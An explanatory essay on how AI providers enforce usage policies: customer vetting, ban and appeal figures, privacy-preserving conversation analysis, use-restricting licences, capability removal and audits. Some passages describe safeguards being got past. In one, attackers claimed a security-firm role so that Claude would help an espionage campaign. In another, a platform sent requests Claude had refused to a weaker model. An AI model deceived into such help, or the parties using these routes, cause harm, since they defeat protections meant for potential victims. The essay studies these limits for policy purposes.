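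The medical entry covers diagnosis, changes to treatment, and interpreting someone's symptoms or test results. The legal entry covers documents for a person to sign or file and advice about their rights. The financial entry covers personal tax advice and recommendations to buy or sell particular investments. Credit and insurance have separate entries.

These rules handle the earlier cases quite well. A doctor may have Claude summarise the discharge letter without meeting extra conditions, because the policy exempts summaries that are not the final recommendation. Where the law permits, an insurer may let Claude approve a claim without human review, but not deny one. The recruiter with ten CVs may ask for a ranking if she reviews it properly and tells the applicants that she used AI.

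In August 2025 Anthropic said that the rules applied only to consumer-facing output, not to uses between businesses. The current version covers anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation, including inside organisations. This makes the policy more sensible but harder to enforce, because a journalist can test a public medical chatbot but not a tool that only an insurer's staff can use.

The policy fits less well when someone asks Claude about her own test results. Read literally, it might require her to have a doctor review the answer before she relies on it, even though she is the person the review is meant to protect. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, avoid this problem by forbidding people to build or offer tools that give "others" tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI also forbids customers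 to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas including medicine, law, insurance and credit.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a similar rule against automated decisions made without human supervision that seriously harm people's rights in high-risk domains, including healthcare, finance and law. Google sets stricter terms for some products. A 2025 version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbade developers to use the service in clinical practice or to provide medical advice, even if a doctor checked the results.

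A policy can be useful to a provider even if the provider never enforces it, so a strict policy is weak evidence that the provider is looking for breaches. When OpenAI restricted licensed advice in 2025, the law firm Baker Donelson observed that OpenAI's tools would still answer medical and legal questions, and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* says Google and Anthropic protect themselves in the same way. In Europe, a clear exclusion may also move the AI Act's high-risk duties from the provider to the deployer under Article 25.

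### Checking customers before they start

OpenAI once tried to judge purposes in advance. According to its policy changelog, it had detailed case-by-case requirements for applications in 2021 and a process called "App Review" by March 2022. In October 2022 it let developers launch without waiting for approval. The next month it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring instead. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, and OpenAI could hardly have reviewed the plans of everyone who signed up.

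Providers now reserve advance checks mostly for dangerous fields and powerful customers. Anthropic has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, where approved applicants can get a model with adjusted safeguards. It may also write different restrictions into contracts with some government customers. OpenAI reviews national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses before allowing them, and can grant a partner an exception for one specified use. It also requires approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, because OpenAI may not deal directly with the people making requests through them.

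Tiered access is a good way to deal with classifiers' frequent false alarms. A security company that tests its clients' networks makes many requests that look like attacks, and a provider that has checked the company's identity and contracts can let most of them through. An unverified claim to be doing such work is much weaker evidence. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests.

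Vetting also doesn't help if someone else gains access to the account. In one case Anthropic published in September 2026, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks, with requests that appeared to come from the legitimate customer.

Ordinary users face lighter checks. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had started asking some users to verify their identity. This makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name. But the man who wants to track his former wife can also pass an identity check, which doesn't reveal why he uploaded her location records.

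Anthropic's rules on surveillance would treat the three people with such records differently. The man may not track a woman without her consent. The daughter may follow her mother's tracker because her mother agreed to it. The detective may not use Claude to monitor a suspect, even with a warrant, unless his agency has a contract that allows it.

### What the enforcement figures show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That was nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported in the January 2026 edition for the second half of 2025. The August 2025 edition reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and a predecessor, *Platform Security* (2025), reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024.

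The eightfold rise in banned accounts does not show that misuse rose eightfold. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, and it gives no breakdown by reason. The rise could also reflect more users, better detection, or one spammer opening thousands of accounts. The number of bans is also a poor measure of harm, because a teenager who lied about her age counts the same as a team building missiles.

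Appeals give some idea of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, equal to 11% of the appeals filed. In the second half of 2024, it received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or 4%. The increase could mean that Anthropic now makes more mistakes or that it has become more willing to admit them. Few banned users appeal, and someone who was wrongly banned may switch to another chatbot instead.

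The figures for child sexual abuse material are more informative because Anthropic separates them by method. It sent 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 of them, software had matched an uploaded file to a known image by its digital fingerprint, and in another 2,018 a classifier had recognised new material. Only 193 reports concerned other conduct or danger, such as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. The figures don't show how common each offence is, but they fit the pattern that software can recognise prohibited files much more easily than it can detect what someone plans to do.

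Threat reports give more detail about fewer cases. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers eight months and seven kinds of misuse, and describes a Russian espionage group whose plans and attacks involved more than 20 organisations. The only misuse in the report that involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, was one case of copying a model's abilities. That may be because these models have better safeguards, or because the people who got past the safeguards also escaped notice.

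Some of the cases also show the limits of bans and blocked requests. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes a consultant in Mali who relied on Claude to build a surveillance system for 25 million phones. Closing his account would not delete software he had already saved. In another case, Claude blocked researchers' requests about altering the chikungunya virus, but the researchers were using a platform that offered several models, and it sent the blocked requests to a competitor's model with weaker safeguards.

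None of these reports can show how much misuse the companies missed. If a provider catches 10,000 forbidden uses, the true number could be 11,000 or a million. A company could estimate its detection rate by having testers make forbidden requests from ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many its staff catch. The estimate would be reliable only for the tricks the testers thought of, but outsiders would learn more from it than from another total of banned accounts.

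### Measuring use without reading conversations

Providers can also measure misuse in a sample of all conversations, including those that no classifier flagged. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from one week, which the company analysed with a tool called Anthropic Insights. About 0.51% of US conversations on Anthropic's consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke the election rules made up about 0.002%.

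If that last figure is a share of the whole sample, it represents five conversations, and the true rate could easily be twice as high. The tool also counts only the violations it detects.

A company can do such analysis without showing anyone's conversations to its staff. Clio, an earlier tool that Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation without private details, groups similar summaries, and discards groups too small to keep the people in them anonymous. Staff then see a description such as "help with cover letters" and the size of the group. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of their conversations broke the rules on its own.

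Aggregate analysis is therefore good at finding patterns across many accounts, and it can show a provider which of its rules people break most often. Because it hides small groups by design, it will also hide an individual stalker.

### Licences that forbid uses

A developer who publishes weights can still attach a licence that forbids certain uses. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories had such licences, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a set of downloadable health models, forbids developers from, among other things, inferring sensitive information about people without legally required consent. Google would have no way to notice if a developer did this on her own laptop.

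Adopting a restrictive licence also doesn't ensure that others comply with it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt and colleagues traced published models into the applications built with them. In 35.5% of these steps from model to application, the programmer removed the restrictive clauses by releasing the application under a more permissive licence. This doesn't show that anyone then used the model for a forbidden purpose, and most of the applications may be harmless. But people who download them may never learn about the original developer's restrictions.

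The best-known breach involved Meta's Llama, whose licence terms prohibited military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early version of Llama to build a tool called ChatBIT. They had trained the model further on about 100,000 military dialogues to answer questions and help with intelligence work. The researchers did not say in their paper whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

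Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it could do little else. It could not delete the researchers' copy, and a Chinese court was unlikely to punish a military academy for breaking an American company's licence. Reuters learned of the project only because the researchers had published a paper about it, so nobody knows how many similar projects have gone unpublished. Later that month Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, so in effect its ban on military use now depended on the user's country.

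Llama was already an old model by then, and 100,000 dialogues is a small amount of training data, so the case is weak evidence that the licence failure gave China a significant military advantage. It is much better evidence of the limits of licences, which influence people who want to obey them, such as a hospital whose lawyers read the terms before anyone installs the model. To enforce a licence against anyone else, the developer has to discover the breach, find out who is responsible and sue them where a court is willing to act.

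### Removing a capability before release

If nobody can supervise a model after release, its developer can try to make it worse at dangerous tasks beforehand. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot released the model on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November.

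The model therefore failed about twice as much of the test as it otherwise would have, but it was still far more capable than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. This is probably because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering should work better for knowledge that few other tasks need, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous. Even then, somebody with the weights and the missing documents could try to train the knowledge back in.

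Capability removal is a data-based limit on training, so a hospital's security team gets the same weakened model as a criminal. It also cannot address most of the decisions that worry regulators. For example, a developer could not remove a model's ability to rank job applicants without also removing its ability to compare two documents.

### When enforcement means reading the letter

Enforcing restrictions on purpose can expose the same data that restrictions based on sensitivity would protect. For example, a provider that wants to know why an insurer sends it discharge letters has to read some of them. A hospital may have good reasons to demand that the provider keep none of its data, but the provider then cannot investigate later whether hospital staff misused the model.

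Stored logs are a danger even if the provider is honest. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order remained in force until September. It did not affect business customers whose agreements already prevented OpenAI from keeping their data, because OpenAI had no logs from them to preserve.

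One way to reduce the conflict is to run the check on the customer's own machines. The hospital would run the provider's classifier on its own server and send back only a count of alarms. On a phone, the whole check could happen on the device. Whoever controls the machine can switch the classifier off, though secure chips can partly solve this by producing a signed record that the approved software ran unchanged. The classifier would still make mistakes, and the provider could no longer look at the flagged requests to correct them.

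Providers could also require deployers to attest to what they are doing. A model provider could copy the American credit bureaus and require an insurer to certify every year that a doctor reviews each denial. The provider would not have to see any patient's letter. An insurer can lie, but a false statement signed by a named executive gives a regulator something definite to prosecute. Attestation works best on organisations that have money and a reputation to lose.

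The third reply is to let an outside auditor read material that the provider may not read. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy provides for such audits, although a separate contract could. The auditor would visit the insurer, promise to keep patients' information secret, and tell the provider only whether the insurer had followed the rules. She could also check what the insurer's doctors did after the model made its recommendation, which is information that never reaches the provider's servers.

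An auditor can discover a common practice by reading relatively few files. If the insurer skips the review in 1% of denials, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such case. If a single employee abuses the system in one case out of 10,000, a sample of that size has only a 3% chance of including one. Audits are therefore much better at testing an organisation's habits than at catching one dishonest person, and they work only if the insurer gives the auditor a complete list of cases to sample from. An auditor whom the insurer hires and pays also has a reason to be lenient, so the provider should choose the auditor and make the insurer pay.
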